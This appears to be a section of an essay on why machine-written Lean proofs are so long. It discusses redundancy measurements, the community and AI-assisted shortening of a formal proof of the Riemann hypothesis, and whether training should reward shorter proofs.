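Studies so far show that machine-written proofs are long, but not whether they have to be. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, tried to find out by comparing each proof with shorter versions of itself. He took a random sample of 96 of the 524 projects in OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics, with about 36,000 theorems, and compared it with Mathlib and two human research projects.

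His method depends on when an intermediate claim saves space. Suppose the proof of a claim takes 10 steps and the author needs the claim three times. Writing it out each time takes 30 steps. Proving it once and then referring to it takes 10 steps for the proof, one to introduce the claim and three to use it, or 14 in all. If the author needs the claim only once, the same arrangement takes 12 steps instead of 10. In general, a claim with a proof of *p* steps that the author uses *u* times saves space if

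(*u* − 1)*p* > *u* + 1.

Aryal calculated the size of each proof as written, with every intermediate claim removed, and with the set of claims that made it smallest among those his program could find. The table covers proofs of at least 10 steps. The last row is an estimate, based on his averages, of how much the best set of claims would shorten a typical proof.

| | Mathlib | Human research projects | OpenAI |
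|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs that are longer with their claims than without | 13% | 26% | 40% |
| Share of the possible saving that the author's choice of claims can achieve | 73% | 61% | 31% |
| The same share in proofs that use no automation | 86% | 82% | 55% |
| Further shortening possible | 2% | 5% | 10% |

(Automation here means Lean's built-in procedures for routine steps such as arithmetic. They leave long, repetitive records in a proof, which an author can't tidy up.)

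Many claims in OpenAI's proofs do not shorten them, and the proofs lack other claims that would. By this measure, they are more redundant than human-written proofs. But when Aryal excluded proofs that use automation, the claims in OpenAI's proofs were no more compressible than those in Mathlib's human-written proofs.

The compression-debt study found that agents divide their proofs into too few lemmas, which seems to contradict Aryal's finding. The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of saving. Aryal looked at one proof at a time, where an extra claim is wasteful if it is used only once. The same claim might be valuable as a separate lemma if ten other proofs could use it. Asher and Pellegrino's figures suggest that AI systems often leave such claims inside individual proofs, where other proofs can't use them.

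Aryal's method also recognises only exact repetition. Suppose a proof shows separately that 6 × 7, 10 × 11 and 14 × 15 are even. The three passages differ, so the method finds nothing to share. A mathematician would notice that one of any two consecutive numbers is even, prove once that *n*(*n* + 1) is always even, and use that result three times. Much of the brevity of mathematics comes from finding general statements like this, and none of these studies measures how many are missing from the machine-written proofs.

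Removing waste inside individual proofs would shorten a typical OpenAI proof by only about 10%, far too little to explain a factor of 20. The rest of the difference could come from missing general lemmas and unnecessary detours, which an editor can fix, or from arguments that really are longer. Someone who wants to learn from the proofs needs to find out which by trying to shorten one, because editing helps only in the first case.

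### What editing has removed

According to Barlark's summary, later review and maintenance shorten human proofs by only a few per cent over several years. That rate is far too slow to close a twentyfold gap, but people had usually tidied these proofs before publishing them, so there was less to remove.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has changed much faster. Dehaye (2026) reports in *News from the front lines of AI disruption* that the Lean community shortened it by about a fifth within a week. On 25 November, five days after the proof's release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published a version they had rewritten with Claude. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein describes two editions in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. He confirmed that the compact one proves exactly the same theorems as the original.

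| Version | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|
| Original | 17.5 million |
| Original after trimming by the Lean community | 13.7 million |
| Readable edition | 300,000 (Rubinstein) or 478,000 (Dehaye) |
| Compact edition | 76,000 |

The compact edition is about 230 times shorter than the original. Line counts depend on formatting, which may be why the two counts of the readable edition differ, but formatting cannot explain a reduction of more than 99%. Nearly all of the original proof was redundant. At 50 lines to a page, the original would fill 350,000 pages and the compact edition about 1,500. That is still a lot to read, but a group of specialists could divide it among themselves.

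The reduction then slowed. Dehaye, who once worked on related mathematics, found that contributors made more than 2,000 further changes to the readable edition by 27 November without making it shorter. The final theorem depended on only 1.5% fewer definitions and lemmas. He thinks that small edits have reached their limit and that further progress needs a larger step, such as bringing in a suitable general identity. Two days is too short to show that the remaining argument can't be compressed, and the compact edition fits it into far fewer lines.

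Rubinstein has also used several AI systems to write a guide to the proof in ordinary mathematical language. The second draft, dated two days after the proof's release, has 265 pages. It outlines an argument short enough for a person to read, reducing the Riemann hypothesis to 13 statements in classical terms, but it doesn't fully prove any of them.

A machine-written proof can also be enormous when its ideas are already familiar, so the length of a Lean proof is a poor sign of how foreign its concepts are. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude's Lean proof of the theorem has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Asher and Pellegrino count about 2.4 million lines in all of Mathlib. Some of the extra length probably covers background that Mathlib lacked.

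### Rewarding shorter proofs

Machine-written proofs may be long only because nobody trained the models to write short ones. If training rewards a model for every proof that Lean accepts, a proof with a thousand unnecessary lines gets the same reward as an elegant one. Rewarding brevity as well might produce shorter proofs.

Some evidence suggests that language models' proofs don't have to be long. Aryal describes ProofOptimizer, a model trained to simplify proofs, which more than halved the length of machine-written proofs of competition problems. He also notes that the first language-model prover for Lean, in 2021, found shorter proofs than Mathlib's in more than a third of cases. Claude's part in rewriting the Riemann proof is further evidence, although Anthropic's researchers also worked on that.

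Simple edits shorten proofs less. Bourigault (2026), in *LeanPolish*, tested a program that makes small changes to a proof and keeps those that Lean still accepts. It removed 19.7% of the text from one prover's solutions to a set of competition problems and 6.1% on a harder set, but almost nothing from Mathlib. From two newer provers' solutions to the same eight problems, it removed only 2.7% and 1.2%. The newer proofs may contain less of this kind of waste, though eight problems are too few to be sure. As with Aryal's figures, a small saving from local edits doesn't rule out a large one from reorganising the whole argument, as happened with the Riemann proof.

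Shorter proofs are not always easier to understand. Sernau's readable edition is at least four times as long as the compact one. Proofs in Mathlib use 74% of their intermediate claims only once. These claims make a proof longer but help a reader see where it is going. A model rewarded only for brevity would learn to leave them out.

The Euclid experiment gives another reason to be cautious about rewarding short proofs. GPT-6 Astra wrote the shortest AI proofs, averaging 375 words, but took a different route from Euclid's in 35% of the propositions. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 702 words and took a different route in only 7%. A better reward might depend on whether later proofs can reuse a model's lemmas, or on whether readers can adapt the proof's ideas to a new problem. The second would be a version of Michie's standard for ultra-strong learning, and much harder to measure than length.

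### What a proof leaves out

These measurements are encouraging for proofs, but they don't show whether the concepts inside a network can be stated briefly. A Lean proof has to build on definitions that people wrote, but nothing in training forces a network's internal activity to do the same.

A proof may also leave out the concept that led the model to it. The record of a chess game is short and readable by any player, but it doesn't show why AlphaZero preferred one move to another. Schut and colleagues had to look inside the network to find that out. The 76,000 lines of the compact edition prove the Riemann hypothesis but don't show what made Claude's approach look promising. Mathematicians who study the proof may work out their own explanation of why it works, and that would be enough to understand the theorem, even if it isn't the idea that guided the search.
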